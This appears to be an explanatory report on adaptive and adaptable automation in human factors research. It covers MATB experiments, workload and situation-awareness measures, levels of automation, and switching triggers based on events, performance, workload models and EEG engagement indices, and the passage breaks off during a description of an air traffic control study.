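# Adaptive and Adaptable Automation: Who Decides How Much the Machine Does, and When

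## What are adaptive and adaptable automation?

Adaptive and adaptable automation are two ways of changing how much of a job a machine does while the job is under way. In adaptive automation the system changes its own share of the work, while in adaptable automation the operator, such as a pilot, controller, driver or plant supervisor, makes the change. In static automation, by contrast, a designer sets the division of labour in advance and it stays the same during work. Psychologists and engineers have studied these arrangements since the 1970s, mostly with aircraft in mind.

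### One task, three arrangements

A simulated cockpit shows the difference between adaptive and adaptable automation. A student uses a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a set of cross hairs while she also pumps fuel between tanks and watches gauges. The computer can take over the joystick task for her.

With static automation, the experimenter sets the tracking task to manual or automatic before the session and doesn't change it. If a pump fails just as a gauge goes wrong, the student has to cope with the same division of work she started with.

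Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues built the other two versions in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. In the adaptive one, electrodes on the scalp recorded the electrical activity of the participant's brain (the electroencephalogram, or EEG). Every two seconds, a computer calculated an index of engagement from the latest 20 seconds of recording. Changes in that index switched the tracking task between manual and automatic, and the participant had no key to override the switching.

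In the adaptable version there were no electrodes. A participant who felt her performance slipping could press the spacebar, and the computer would do the tracking for 10 seconds before handing it back. She could do this as often as she liked. Even here the operator's control was not complete, since she chose when each automatic spell began but a timer chose when it ended. (The experimenters took the 10 seconds from the average length of an automatic spell in the adaptive version.)

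### The test bed and the measures

Both experiments ran on a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, or MATB, the standard laboratory stand-in for cockpit work. Comstock and Arnegard (1992), in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research*, described the original, which they wrote at the US space agency NASA so that researchers could study flight-like work without recruiting pilots. It puts four tasks on one screen:

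- **Tracking:** keep a moving target centred with the joystick. An automatic mode imitates an autopilot.
- **System monitoring:** watch two warning lights and four dials, and press a key when one of them departs from normal.
- **Communications:** listen for one's own call sign among others and retune a radio as instructed.
- **Resource management:** hold two fuel tanks at 2,500 units each while they drain, by default at 800 units a minute, using eight pumps that sometimes fail.

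Laboratories have rewritten the battery many times since. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) traces versions from NASA, the US Air Force and several universities before adding a new one. Researchers also drop or alter tasks to suit their question. Bailey and colleagues left out the radio task and changed the monitoring task so that participants checked another automated system and had to act only when it missed a fault. Two studies that use the MATB can therefore give participants rather different tasks.

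Experiments of this kind usually measure two things besides performance. One is mental workload, the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the work is taking up. The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, one's own performance, effort and frustration. People rate each from 0 to 100. They then go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and pick, for each pair, the one that mattered more to how loaded they felt. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average:

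workload = (sum of weight × rating) ÷ 15

If the person chooses mental demand in all five of its comparisons, its rating counts for a third of the total. The method is limited for studying automation that changes during work, because the simulation has to stop while the person answers. Vogl and colleagues replaced it with a single rating from 1 to 10, which the operator gives at regular intervals without pausing the simulation. They call this an imperfect solution.

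The other measure is situation awareness, which Mica Endsley defined in 1988 as having three parts: knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Most of the field uses her definition, but tests often measure only some of these parts. Bailey and colleagues blanked the screen after each 15-minute trial and asked participants for the current values of five displays. This tested whether participants had noticed and remembered the readings, but much less whether they understood them or could predict what would happen next.

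### Levels of automation

A machine can do part of a task as well as all or none of it, and the level of automation is how much it does. The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who listed ten levels in 1987. Prinzel (2003), in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*, reproduces them in full. Shortened, and applied to the fuel pumps, they run like this:

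1. The operator works every pump without help.
2. The computer sets out the possible pump settings, or recommends one.
3. The computer recommends a setting and carries it out if the operator approves.
4. The computer announces a setting and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time.
5. The computer acts alone, and may or may not tell the operator afterwards.

The tracking task in Bailey and colleagues' experiments could only be fully manual or fully automatic, the two ends of this scale. Other systems change in smaller steps. US Navy researchers also distinguished handing over a whole task from partitioning it, where the machine does some parts and the operator does the rest.

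### The problem that switching is meant to solve

The demand on an operator varies during a flight, but a designer who must choose one level of automation for the whole flight will tend to choose one that suits the average demand. This leaves people overloaded at the peaks and idle in the quiet spells. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) made this their central argument in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*. Help with a given function may be essential to a pilot at one moment and useless at another. The need for help also depends on the pilot, since a very good one has capacity to spare under a workload that fully occupies an average one. They noted reports of boredom in highly automated airliners. They also noted that pilots usually turned the automatic system off and flew by hand during the approach to landing, when the workload is very high, which suggests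 that fixed automation was giving the least help when pilots needed it most.

Idleness matters because the operator must take over if the automation fails. In a 1981 experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues describe, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel asked some people to steer a tracking system and others only to watch it. The watchers were slower to notice sudden changes in the system's behaviour, probably because they could not feel the controls. In a 1987 experiment that replaced tracking with assigning customers to queues, however, people caught more errors when they only watched. But they were watching a replay of their own earlier session, which may have given them a second chance at the hard cases. Parasuraman and colleagues thought passive watching might impair detection only in continuous tracking, but said the evidence was thin.

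A fixed, intermediate level of automation, in which person and computer share a task, might also keep the operator involved without any switching. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 article in *Ergonomics*, explored this approach. Because a better-chosen fixed level might provide some of the benefits expected of switching, a comparison with static automation depends a good deal on which static level the experimenter picks.

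### Where the idea came from

Early designers of automation permanently assigned each function to either people or machines, using lists like the one the psychologist Paul Fitts made in 1951 of what each does better. In *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, a history by people who took part, Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) trace the alternative to fixed assignment to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960, and credit the engineer William Rouse with the first systematic work on it at the level of human behaviour.

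In 1976 and 1977, Rouse proposed adaptive aiding, in which a computer takes on tasks according to how busy the operator is at that moment. When he and his colleagues presented the idea to pilots in 1974 and 1975, their responses ranged, in his words, "from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule"; by 1987 he found pilots positive, though still conservative. Experiments followed, including Morris, Rouse and Ward's (1988) *Studies of dynamic task allocation in an aerial search environment*, in which people identified targets while doing a tracking task, and the identification could pass between person and computer.

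When Rouse described the idea in 1988, he made an argument that still divides the field. He wrote that aid should increase when performance would otherwise become unacceptable, and that the aid would probably have to start the change itself because the person who needs help would by then be too busy to ask for it.

Sustained testing began with the US Navy's Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits programme. The programme started in about 1989 or 1990, judging by Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, which reports on its third and fourth years. Hancock and colleagues give 1980, which looks like a mistake. The programme's researchers modified NASA's task battery to test whether adaptive automation helped before anyone put it into a fighter. They had little evidence to work from, and Morrison's chart of the possible designs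 uses a symbol of a head being scratched to mark where data were scarce or missing.

NASA's work in the 1990s concentrated on signals from the body. Alan Pope and two colleagues published the EEG engagement index in 1995, and Bailey and colleagues later used it to drive their adaptive version. By 2006, "adaptive" and "adaptable" had become separate terms, as the title of Prinzel and Kaber's literature review for NASA, *Adaptive and Adaptable Automation Design*, shows.

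### Who may make the switch

The level of automation describes who does the task, which is separate from who has the authority to change that level. This authority also comes in degrees, and the Army's version of the task battery offers several of them on one screen. Each task has a switch that the operator can click at any time to turn its automation on or off. The experimenter can also enable a light behind the switch that flashes when performance on the task falls below a threshold, as a suggestion to turn the automation on. Finally, the experimenter can program a forced handover, in which the automation takes over the task without the operator's approval and disables the off switch until a set time has passed or performance has recovered.

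The decision to switch can belong to the operator alone, to a system that proposes a switch and waits for approval, to a system that announces a switch and makes it unless the operator vetoes it, or to the system alone. These steps resemble Sheridan's levels and are easy to confuse with them. A computer might need permission to take over the fuel pumps and then run them without further approval, which combines low authority over the switch with a high level of automation afterwards.

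Real systems can be hard to classify as adaptive or adaptable. Parasuraman and colleagues describe Aegis, a combat system on US Navy ships. The commander sets rules beforehand, and an event such as an enemy aircraft at a given range then starts the preparation of a missile. Aegis counts as adaptive because the system makes the switch during the fight, even though a person wrote the rule. An ordinary autopilot with an off button is adaptable in the limited sense that the pilot can turn it off. An operator who hands over a task is still responsible for how it turns out. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, point out that separating the task from the responsibility creates new work for the operator, who now has to monitor the machine and coordinate with it.

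The meaning of "adaptive" has shifted along this range. Mark Scerbo, a psychologist at Old Dominion University and one of Bailey's co-authors, held that both the user and the system can start a change in a truly adaptive system, whereas only the user can in an adaptable one. The Navy programme likewise described control as shared between human and machine. Later authors mostly distinguish the terms by who holds the authority. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review of 181 documents, Bernabei and Costantino (2024) call automation adaptable if the operator has it, adaptive if the machine has it, and hybrid if it varies between them. Scerbo's shared system comes closest to their hybrid. Bernabei and Costantino still use "adaptive automation" for all three because it is the most common term in the literature, so a paper's title does not reliably show who was in control.

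From here on, this report uses the later, narrower meanings of the terms, in which the system does the switching in adaptive automation and the operator does it in adaptable automation. The EEG experiment fits this meaning of "adaptive" better than it fits Scerbo's, since its participants could not start a switch themselves. The trigger that prompts an adaptive system to switch may be an event, the operator's performance, a model of the operator or a signal from the operator's body.

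### Changing the work or changing the display

Some systems adapt without taking over any work. Feigh and colleagues sort adaptations into four kinds and count them all as adaptive automation. The system can change who does a task, when the task happens, how the system and the user exchange information, or what information the user sees. A car's map that zooms out on the motorway changes only what the driver sees and takes over none of the driving. The experiments on switching mostly concern the first kind. Here, "switch" means a change in the level of automation or in who does a task.

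The Communications Scheduler, an experimental system for soldiers, can change both who does a job and how information is presented. When it detects that a soldier's workload is high, it takes over the sorting of incoming messages. It also changes the order in which messages appear, and makes the soldier call them up when ready instead of pushing them onto the screen as they arrive. Only the sorting is a switch, because only it moves a job from the soldier to the machine.

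## How can events, performance or a model of the operator trigger a switch?

A system like the Communications Scheduler, which steps in when workload is high, needs some way of detecting that. Nobody can observe workload directly. Designers instead pick something they can observe, such as an event or the operator's results, and write a rule that connects it to a switch. (The next section covers signals from the brain and body.)

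### Events

An event trigger switches the automation when an event the designer listed in advance occurs. The event can be a change in the surroundings or in the machine, a stage of the mission, a time or a place. Bindewald (2015) charts all of these in *Adaptive Automation Design and Implementation*, following a classification by Feigh and colleagues.

In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski describe event triggers for a warship's command centre. The crew must classify each track, the computer's record of a nearby aircraft or vessel, as friendly, neutral or hostile. If a track comes within a set distance of the ship and nobody has identified it, the system deals with that track itself. Another trigger fires when a hostile missile reaches a certain range and the crew hasn't engaged it. The distances stand in for time, since each marks a point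 at which the crew or the system must act soon to keep the ship safe.

De Greef and Arciszewski call this local aiding because the machine takes over one neglected object and leaves the rest of the work alone. An operator who isn't overloaded may still neglect an object because they are distracted or are putting off a decision with serious consequences.

An event trigger is fast and doesn't require measuring the operator. In *Initiators and Triggering Conditions for Adaptive Automation in Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2014), Le Blanc and Oxstrand reviewed triggers for nuclear control rooms and thought that events might be the simplest to build. They recommended event triggers for emergencies that leave the operator no time to respond. Their main evidence is a 2000 experiment by Moray, Inagaki and Itoh, in which event-triggered automation improved performance during severe accidents.

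Event triggers usually ignore how well the operator is coping. They take a task from an expert with time to spare just as they would from an overwhelmed novice, and they don't help an operator who is struggling with a run of small, unlisted problems. The naval triggers partly avoid taking tasks from operators who are coping, because they fire only when the crew has failed to act. But they don't help an operator who has too many tracks to watch if none has yet met a trigger condition. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore kept event triggers as a safety net and used other evidence to detect general overload.

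### Performance

With a performance trigger, the system raises the level of automation when the operator's performance falls below a threshold and lowers it when performance recovers. This keeps the operator involved whenever he or she can handle the task.

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reports a series of experiments on such a trigger at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. One person supervised several simulated drones and did several kinds of task, but the level of automation changed only for image analysis. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance* (Miller, 2013) uses the same simulation and describes the rule in detail.

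In Miller's version, the operator had to count the green diamonds on each image. At the low level, the computer offered eight possible answers. At the medium level, it also highlighted its recommendation. At the high level, it showed only its recommendation, which the operator could accept or reject. If the operator did nothing for 20 seconds, the computer accepted the recommendation automatically.

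Performance on five tasks determined the level. For each task the experimenters set an expected time, a window of three seconds around the average from earlier trials:

| Task | What the operator does | Expected time (seconds) | Weight in Miller's priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red aircraft | Click on an unidentified aircraft when it appears on the map | 6–9 | 5 |
| Allocation | Assign new imaging targets to drones | 6–9 | 6 |
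| Rerouting | Check and approve new routes | 33–36 | 6 |
| Image analysis | Count the diamonds | 10–13 | 1 |
| Health | Click on a warning light that has turned yellow | 8–11 | 1 |

In the basic rule, which ignores the weights, the computer kept a running tally that started at 2. Each task that took longer than expected added 1, each faster one subtracted 1, and a time inside the window changed nothing. When the tally reached 5, the image task's automation went up a level, and when it reached 0, the automation went down a level. After either switch, the tally returned to 2. Starting from 2, it took three slow tasks to add automation but only two fast ones to remove it.

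This asymmetry was a correction to the first experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, in which the thresholds did not favour stepping down and the system raised the level more often than it lowered it. That left operators at high levels of automation, where they are more likely to become complacent. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the upward drift to the automation's help, which tended to improve performance at high levels and so made the condition for stepping down harder to meet.

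Their explanation seems incomplete. If good scores lower the level, better scores should lower it sooner, unless the standard is stricter at higher levels. Miller's results suggest another possible reason. In her experiment, accuracy on the images rose from about 62 percent at the low level to 72 percent at the medium level and 86 percent at the high level, but the average time per image hardly changed (12.0, 11.9 and 12.5 seconds). Many people still counted the diamonds themselves, and some counted again when the computer's answer differed from theirs. Because the rule used only times, more automation could improve the work without producing the fast times needed to bring the level back down.

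On either account, the scores measured the operator and the machine together, so a good score at a high level of automation is weak evidence of how the operator would do with less help. Making it easier for the system to reduce automation lets it test this. It removes some help and restores it if performance then suffers.

Ruff and Calhoun compared both versions of the trigger with static automation. With the original thresholds, adaptive automation improved performance on the image task and other tasks, and participants preferred it. With the asymmetric thresholds, it improved speed and accuracy on the image task while keeping operators at lower levels of automation. The results are encouraging, but they depend on the level chosen for the static condition, which Ruff and Calhoun do not report.

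The benefit may also have come from changing the automation level at all, which could have held people's attention better, rather than from what triggered the change. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, compared performance-triggered switches with time-based ones and found no significant difference in performance between the two groups. But the experiment had only 24 participants, and the performance-triggered group had more switches, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

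Performance measures can also mislead when an operator does well on the wrong tasks. One participant in an earlier experiment reported rushing through the health task, which took a single click, because it was easier than analysing images. The fast clicks made the participant's performance look good and kept the level of automation low while other tasks suffered.

Miller tried to fix this by weighting each task. She divided its priority by how often it occurred, doubled the result and rounded down. Red aircraft had a priority of 45 and appeared 17 times in a trial, so their weight was 5. The tally in this version started at 4, and the level went up when the tally reached 8. One slow response to a red aircraft was therefore enough to raise the level, while it took four slow responses to warning lights.

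She tested the two rules on 32 people, 16 with each. The weighted rule changed the level about twice as often (seven to nine times in a 15-minute trial, compared with about four) but did not significantly improve performance on the image task or the red aircraft. Participants under the weighted rule said the automation surprised them less. Only this question, of the 11 asked after each trial, showed a significant difference, so the result may be due to chance.

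The expected times were too long for these participants, which may have made the comparison less sensitive. On average, they clicked on the red aircraft after 3.8 seconds, compared with an expected 6 to 9, and finished rerouting in about 25 seconds, compared with an expected 33 to 36. Ordinary responses to those tasks would therefore have counted as reasons to reduce the automation, and under the weighted rule a single one could trigger a reduction.

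A performance trigger fires only after performance has begun to decline, and by then the operator may have missed something important. Better thresholds would not remove this delay. The trigger also needs a steady supply of tasks that the computer can score. Le Blanc and Oxstrand doubted that a highly automated reactor would provide one, because its operators would mostly watch, leaving few actions to measure.

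They also pointed out that many experiments compare performance-triggered automation only with manual work. Automation that doesn't fail usually improves on manual work, so we learn little about the trigger from such a comparison. They found two studies that compared a performance trigger with another kind of control. A heart-rate trigger did better in one, and the operator's own choice did better on one of the tasks in the other.

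### Models

Several of Miller's participants wanted help based on upcoming work. One, with five images due, wanted the level of automation to change "before I get the chance to perform poorly". A model trigger can do this because it estimates the operator's load from the tasks in hand and switches the level when the estimate is too high.

In the simplest version, designers predict how demanding each part of the job will be and set its level of automation in advance. Le Blanc and Oxstrand describe an experiment from 1999 in which automation rose and fell with the predicted workload. Performance was better than with manual control or with automation that increased when the predicted workload was low. This shows that automating the busy periods helps, but not that a model finds those periods better than another trigger would.

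**The naval model.** De Greef and Arciszewski's system makes its estimate during the work. It uses a theory by Mark Neerincx, in which mental load depends on three things:

- **Time occupied:** the share of the available time that the tasks fill. A common rule of thumb is that this should not exceed 70 to 80 percent.
- **Task-set switching:** how often the person has to turn from one kind of task or object to another.
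- **Level of information processing:** how much thought the work needs. Routine actions need little, and unfamiliar problems need a lot.

A ship's computer can't measure an officer's workload directly, but it can estimate it from three counts. The total number of tracks indicates how much of the officer's time is occupied, and the number of different objects and tasks indicates how much switching the work requires. The number of unknown, suspect and hostile tracks indicates how difficult the thinking is, since an officer has to think for longer about an unidentified aircraft than about a friendly one. When the estimated load is too high, the system takes over some of the tracks, and it returns them when the load falls. De Greef and Arciszewski call this global aiding. They don't give a formula for combining the three counts, so anyone building the system would have to decide how to weight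 them.

They first checked whether the counts matched the workload people felt. Eighteen students identified tracks in a simplified version of the job and rated their workload from 1 to 5 every 100 seconds. The easy scenario had 9 tracks, one of which behaved in a hostile way. The middle one had 19, with 7 hostile, and the hard one had 34, with 16 hostile. The ratings differed significantly between all three. The scenarios differed greatly, though, and because the number and difficulty of the tracks rose together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

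In the second experiment, eight members of the Royal Netherlands Navy worked through scenarios about smuggling and conventional warfare. The smuggling scenarios contained more ambiguous tracks. As the model predicted, the participants did worse in these scenarios, taking longer to respond and leaving more tracks unidentified, but they did not rate their workload any higher.

De Greef and Arciszewski's explanation is that the officers kept their workload comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of missing something outside it. One officer said that his rating should have been 5 much of the time, because he had not finished the work. If this is right, a trigger based on how busy the officers felt would have missed the problem, but one based on the number of tracks would have detected it.

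Rouse and his colleagues had earlier treated the operator's work as a queue. *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976) describes tasks that arrive at random and two "servers" who can handle them, the pilot and the computer. The designer has to decide when the computer should start work. In *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, Chu and Rouse (1979) used a threshold to decide when the computer should take on tasks and when it should give them up.

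A small example shows why this is attractive. Suppose that tasks arrive at random at an average of 4 a minute and that the operator, working alone, clears them at an average of 5 a minute. In the standard model of a single queue, which assumes that the time each task takes also varies at random, the average number of tasks in the system, including the one in progress, is

arrival rate ÷ (clearing rate − arrival rate) = 4 ÷ (5 − 4) = 4

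The operator is fast enough on average, but tasks pile up whenever several arrive close together.

Now suppose that a computer doubles the clearing rate to 10 a minute whenever 3 or more tasks are present. To find the new average, give the empty state a value of 1. The value for each further task is the previous value multiplied by the arrival rate over the clearing rate. That ratio is 4/5 for the first two tasks and 4/10 for every task after that:

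| Tasks present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.256 | 0.102 | 0.068 |

The values add up to about 2.87. Those for 3 or more tasks add up to about 0.43, so the aid runs about 15 percent of the time (0.43 ÷ 2.87). Multiplying each number of tasks by its likelihood, adding the results and dividing by the same total gives an average of about 1.27 tasks in the system, down from 4. The average time from a task's arrival to its completion falls from a minute to about 19 seconds.

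If the computer helped with every task, the average would fall further, to 0.67, but the aid would run for 40 percent of the time. The threshold therefore achieves about four-fifths of that improvement while running the aid for well under half as long. It also makes the aid run more when demand rises. If tasks arrived at 6 a minute, an unaided operator would fall steadily further behind, but with the same threshold the average would settle at about 2.4 tasks and the aid would run for about 37 percent of the time.

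In this example the aid stops as soon as the number of tasks drops below 3, so it may start again a moment later. Rouse and colleagues found a remedy in queueing theory, which is to set one threshold for turning the aid on and a lower one for turning it off. If the aid starts at 3 tasks and runs until none are left, it starts about 26 times an hour instead of about 54, although it then runs 22 percent of the time. Where some tasks are more urgent, the rule can count them more heavily, much as Miller's weights did.

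In practice, the operator and the computer may both start on the same task, or each may leave it to the other. In Rouse's simulations, such conflicts became rarer as the person and the computer received more information about each other's actions. A display can easily show the pilot what the computer is doing, but getting the same information from the pilot is harder, because reporting every action would add another task. Rouse and colleagues concluded that the computer would need to infer what the pilot was doing from a model of how people notice events and divide their attention.

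All model triggers depend on the model being right about the operator at that moment. The queueing example assumes that the operator always clears 5 tasks a minute, but people tire, learn and, like the naval officers, leave things undone. Rencken and Durrant-Whyte (1993), in *A quantitative model for adaptive task allocation in human-computer interfaces*, addressed this by measuring the speed and errors of the person and the computer throughout the work and feeding these measurements into the model. This fits the estimate more closely to the individual, but it again requires tasks that a computer can score.

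Recent work offers stronger mathematical guarantees, but they still depend on the model of the operator. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) derives a simpler model of what a driver might do from a detailed computer simulation of human thinking. It then treats driving as a game between the driver and the automation, and searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe whatever the modelled driver does. If the search succeeds, safety is guaranteed mathematically, but only for drivers who behave as the model allows. The paper proposes testing the strategy against the full simulation and correcting the model where the strategy fails, but its case study did not yet include this step.

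### Combining the signs

A hybrid trigger uses more than one kind of evidence, and a cautious one switches the system only when two signs agree. De Greef and Arciszewski combine their count of tracks with two measures of performance. The first is the number of differences between the computer's assessments and the officer's. The computer assesses every track, including those the officer hasn't dealt with, so a growing number suggests that the officer is falling behind. The second is how long the officer takes to respond when the computer points out a difference.

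Each sign is ambiguous on its own. Significant disagreements are rare and response times vary widely, so neither is reliable over a short period. A disagreement may also mean that the computer is wrong. In the naval experiment, the senior officers left more disagreement alerts waiting than their assistants did, apparently because they had been trained to concentrate on the dangerous cases. A trigger based only on alerts could have wrongly registered this as overload.

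The signs are better evidence of the cause when considered together. If the officer has many difficult tracks and responds slowly, overload is a likely explanation, and taking over some tracks should help. An officer who has many tracks but responds promptly is probably coping. Slow responses when there are few tracks suggest another cause, such as distraction, and help with one neglected track may be enough.

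Requiring two signs to agree reduces false alarms but also makes the system miss more real overloads. Suppose that each sign detects 80 percent of overloads and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of normal periods. If their errors are independent, requiring both reduces false alarms to 1 percent of normal periods, but also reduces detection to 64 percent of overloads. A designer might accept that trade-off for routine help, but a missed overload is more dangerous when a missile is incoming, which is a good reason to let an event trigger act alone in emergencies, as the naval design does.

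There is little evidence for hybrid triggers. The naval officers performed clearly better with adaptive automation than without it, but the triggers in that experiment relied mainly on performance and less on the number of tracks. De Greef and Arciszewski base their argument for combining the two on sessions without adaptation, in which both measures changed as the scenarios became harder. They did not compare the hybrid with either trigger alone.

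Requiring the model and the performance measure to agree also delays the switch. A model can predict overload, but a system that waits for poor performance to confirm the prediction acts as late as one triggered by performance alone. Miller suggested a hybrid that avoids this delay. The system would add up the operator's current tasks, weighted by priority, and switch when the total passed a limit set for that operator, based partly on performance. She left this design for future experiments.

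## How can brain and body signals trigger a switch?

When an operator is mostly watching, a performance trigger has little to measure. The operator's brain and heart still produce signals, so a system that records them has evidence in both quiet and busy periods. This evidence is indirect, because an electrode measures a voltage, and getting from that voltage to a decision about who does a task takes several steps, each with its own errors.

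The steps form a closed loop, in which a measured state changes the automation and the automation then changes the state:

1. **Sensing:** electrodes, lights or a camera record a signal from the operator's body.
2. **Cleaning:** software removes the parts of the signal that come from blinks, movement and electrical noise.
3. **Estimating:** a formula or a trained model turns the signal into a number that stands for engagement or workload.
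4. **Deciding:** a rule compares the number with a threshold.
5. **Switching:** the automation takes the task or hands it back, which changes what the operator is doing and therefore the next reading.

### What the sensors measure

EEG electrodes record the tiny voltages that large groups of brain cells produce when they are active together. In *Neuroergonomics*, a review of ways to study the brain at work, Mehta and Parasuraman (2013) report that EEG tracks changes within milliseconds but does not show exactly where they arise.

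Researchers sort the EEG by frequency into bands, including theta (about 4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30). *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002) describes how beta usually dominates in an alert person doing demanding work, alpha in someone awake but less alert, and theta in someone drowsy. But theta at the front of the head also tends to rise when mental work gets harder, so more theta can accompany either too little work or too much.

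Near-infrared imaging measures blood oxygen instead of voltage. A headband shines light through the scalp, and oxygen-rich blood absorbs it differently from oxygen-poor blood, so the returning light shows where the brain is using more blood. The equipment is cheap and portable and copes fairly well with movement, but blood flow responds much more slowly than voltage, and the light reaches only the outer part of the brain.

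Heart-rate variability is how much the time between heartbeats varies, and electrodes on the chest can measure it. It reflects the balance between the nerves that speed the heart up and those that slow it down, and it tends to shrink under strain. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light. A small camera below each eye can measure them.

Each of these signals can reflect more than one mental state. *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems* (Kulkarni and Kuber, 2026), a review of closed-loop systems, lists six states that change alpha power and pupil size. A drop in heart-rate variability can mean hard work, close attention or stress. Kulkarni and Kuber recommend combining sensors, since a pattern across several signals is less ambiguous than any one of them.

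### The NASA engagement index

The system that Bailey and colleagues used for their adaptive condition reduces the EEG to one number:

engagement index = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Each of the three terms is the power in one band, combined from four electrodes on the top and back of the head. The index usually lies between 2 and 20, and a higher value is supposed to mean more engagement.

Suppose a student watching the automatic tracking task has alpha and theta power of 5 units each and beta power of 3. Her index is 20 × 3 ÷ (5 + 5) = 6. A gauge then goes wrong and she starts working hard. Alpha and theta fall to 4 each and beta rises to 4, so the index becomes 20 × 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 10.

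The index lags behind this change because the computer calculates it over a 20-second window and updates it every 2 seconds. Two seconds after the gauge goes wrong, nine-tenths of the window still comes from the quiet period. If the threshold for a switch is 8, the index passes it at the update 12 seconds after the change. With a 4-second window, it would take only 4 seconds, but brief disturbances in the signal would cause more switches.

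Prinzel describes an experiment in which 14 students tried both windows. They averaged 42.4 switches with the short window and 15.9 with the long one, and they tracked the target more accurately with the short one (an average error of 13.1 against 17.9). Tracking scores don't measure how much the extra switches surprised or distracted the students.

### Why a less engaged person gets more work

The computer hands the tracking task back to the person when the index is low and takes it over when the index is high. The aim is to keep the operator involved by giving them more work when their attention fades. The index tends to rise while the person steers and fall while they watch, so the task passes back and forth.

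Engineers call this negative feedback because the system counteracts whatever change it detects, as a thermostat does. Positive feedback would give the task to a person whose engagement was rising and take it from one whose engagement was falling. This would push people towards the extremes of engagement and keep them there for longer.

Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) used this difference to choose a formula in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*. They had no independent measure of engagement to check their candidate indices against, so they ran each one through the loop under both negative and positive feedback. An index that responds to what the person is doing should produce frequent, regular switches under negative feedback and longer, more variable spells between switches under positive feedback. Reversing the rule should make little difference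 if the index is unrelated to the task. Beta ÷ (alpha + theta) showed the expected contrast most strongly.

That study had only six participants, according to *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* (Freeman, 1995), which repeated the test with 36 people and three indices. Beta ÷ (alpha + theta) again produced more switches under negative feedback in all three 16-minute trials. Neither beta ÷ alpha nor 1 ÷ alpha gave a consistent pattern. Average tracking error was slightly lower under negative feedback than positive (11.07 against 12.03), but technical problems left Freeman with performance data for only 18 participants.

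These results show that the chosen index changes depending on whether a person is steering or watching. They are weaker evidence that it measures engagement, because steering also involves moving a hand and following a target, and an index that picked up those movements could produce the same results.

The decision rule also changed. In the early experiments, the computer took the task whenever the index was rising and returned it whenever the index was falling, whatever its level. A bored operator who became slightly more alert could lose the task immediately. NASA's researchers later recorded each person for five minutes beforehand and used that person's average index as the threshold. Tracking had been better overall with the older rule, but they preferred the baseline because people's brain signals differ so much.

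A more recent study shows that the index can badly mislead in a new setting. In *Measuring aviator workload using EEG*, Feltman, Vogl and colleagues (2024) tested eight US Army helicopter pilots in a full-motion simulator. They found out what overloaded each pilot on a first visit, then used this to build that pilot a hard flight for the second. The pilots rated the hard flight as much more demanding than an easy one, but the index was higher in the easy flight, the opposite of what was expected.

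The position of the electrodes may explain this. Feltman and colleagues calculated the index from the front of the head, whereas NASA had recorded further back. Theta at the front of the head rises with mental effort, and it is in the formula's denominator, so more effort could have lowered the index. Whatever the cause, an adaptive system with this setup would have tended to help the pilots during the easy flight and give them more to do during the hard one.

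### Training a classifier on each person

The NASA formula combines the bands the same way for everyone. A trained classifier uses a formula fitted to examples of easy and hard work, often recorded from the person who will use it. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, built such a system for air traffic control and tested it on 12 students finishing a three-year course at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse.

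Each student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic while wearing nine electrodes. The software looked at theta power at the front of the head and alpha power further back. It picked out the features that best separated the two recordings and gave each one a weight. The workload score was then a weighted sum:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + a constant

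During the main test, the software cut the EEG into overlapping two-second pieces. It used a forehead electrode to identify and subtract blinks, which affect the theta band. Controllers also talk and move about, so the software threw out any piece with a very large voltage, a steep drift or a sudden jump. It calculated a score for each remaining piece and averaged the scores over 30 seconds. Controllers helped the team choose 30 seconds as a compromise between following real changes in workload and turning the automation on and off too often.

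The last step was to compare the average with a threshold set for each student. Aricò and colleagues picked the threshold that best caught hard traffic while raising few false alarms. In checks on the calibration recordings, the classifiers were right 75 percent of the time on average.

When a student's score passed the threshold, the radar screen changed. It hid non-critical alerts and aircraft that weren't going to enter the student's sector, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, and made collision warnings more conspicuous. The student still did all the controlling, so the study tested a change of display rather than a switch.

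Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with this help available and one without it. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five. The results were mostly encouraging:

- The help came on significantly more often in heavy traffic than in light traffic.
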